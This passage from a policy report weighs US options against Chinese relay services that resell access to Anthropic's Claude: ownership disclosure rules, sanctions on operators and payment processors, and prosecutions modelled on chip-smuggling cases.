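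It would make AI resellers and large customers disclose their real owners all the way down the chain. It would also track people who move from a restricted company to a new one, screen US investment in offensive AI, and bring in allied countries.

The best argument for this approach is a case that involved no fake accounts. The think tank cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties, but that list restricts only the Pentagon's own purchases, so the sales were lawful. Anthropic's ownership rule would have excluded these subsidiaries. A common disclosure rule would at least make all three developers find out who owns their customers, though each could still decide whom to serve.

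Disclosure works less well against relays. A reseller that lies to Anthropic about its identity can also lie on a government form, and honest aggregators would do most of the paperwork. The comparison with spyware is also weaker here. A regulator can watch the fairly small group of people with the rare skills needed to build spyware, but anyone who can set up a web server can run a relay.

### Whether penalties would reduce the trade

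Uren doubts that the government can dismantle the relay trade, because there is too much money in it and its participants adapt quickly. ChinaTalk (2026), which published Qian's study, describes how each control that US companies added, from phone verification to face scans, led to a business that evades it. If the Treasury sanctioned 100 operators in a market of 5,000, it would remove at most 2% of them, and their customers could switch to other operators within a day.

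The government could have more effect by sanctioning businesses that many relays use, such as a payment processor that may serve hundreds of them. Recent action against the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, offers a model. Uren reports that in the summer of 2026 the Justice Department seized cloud infrastructure the group had used for money laundering, and the Treasury extended its sanctions on the group. However, most of the relays that Chainalysis surveyed don't accept cryptocurrency, so they could keep using Chinese payment apps, which the US government can't easily act against.

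Uren thinks direct action against large companies is more promising. Alibaba has a New York listing, US investors and US operations, which sanctions could threaten. The obstacle is political. In mid-June, according to a Reuters report Uren cites, the administration was due to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Khawam also warns that China could answer sanctions by cutting exports of rare earths, which US industry can't quickly replace.

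In July, after the accusations against Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions. Hansen's article suggests that supporters were still waiting for decisive action in mid-November.

The harm to lawful users depends on the policy tool. The June order took two models away from people everywhere, including Americans it was never meant to exclude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of employees who use AI. Such checks would heavily burden an ordinary business and could invite discrimination against foreign staff. Sanctions on a named operator would harm far fewer people, mostly customers who lose their prepaid balance and any legitimate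 business that the government names by mistake.

### Whether controls strengthen the motive to evade them

Another objection is that US pressure makes the problem worse. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes a loop. US controls make foreign chips scarce, so Chinese AI companies depend more on domestic chips, which local governments subsidise. That gives the companies a stronger reason to serve the state's priorities and to acquire capabilities by any available route, including distillation. The US responds to distillation by tightening its controls, which starts the loop again.

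A development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if the company uses domestic chips and 30% if it doesn't. Sun's evidence explains why a company would choose Chinese chips much better than it explains why one would distil Claude. He acknowledges that labs may distil Claude simply because US models are easy to access.

The loop also depends on chip controls to start it by making chips scarcer, which punishing a relay wouldn't do. Punishing relays could have a related effect, though, because programmers who lost Claude would probably pay for Chinese models instead, giving the companies that make them more revenue and user feedback. Anthropic's ban on sales to China already has that effect, and relays only partly offset it.

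Sun accepts that enforcement has raised Chinese companies' costs and slowed some transfers of capability, and that each prosecution may deter others. He advises adding measures that achieve what enforcement can't, such as attracting more of the world's AI researchers to the United States.

### What prosecution and payment tracing have achieved

US prosecutors have focused on hardware. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On October 1 they arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026).

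*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eleven people have been charged in the four cases since November 2025 and two have pleaded guilty. The $974 million total can't include every case, because Sun puts a single prosecution announced in March at $2.5 billion.

Chip smuggling works much like the resale of Claude. A front company buys the chips lawfully, the paperwork lists a false customer, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. But chips clearly need an export licence and leave shipping records, and some of the accused smugglers live in the United States. By contrast, a relay operator may be in China, reselling a service that needs no licence.

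The US does not yet appear to have brought a criminal case against anyone for running one of these relays. Khawam thinks that charges based on fraudulent credentials might fit, but that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce. The closest precedent, Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys, was a civil case.

Chainalysis's payment-tracing research gives investigators wallets to follow, but it hasn't yet led to a publicly reported seizure from a relay.

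Prosecutors should probably start with the parts of the supply chain inside the United States. If resellers use US shell companies to sign contracts with Anthropic or AWS, those companies have registration papers, bank accounts and perhaps directors within reach of a US court. A fraud case against one of them also wouldn't require a judge to decide whether an answer from Claude is an export.
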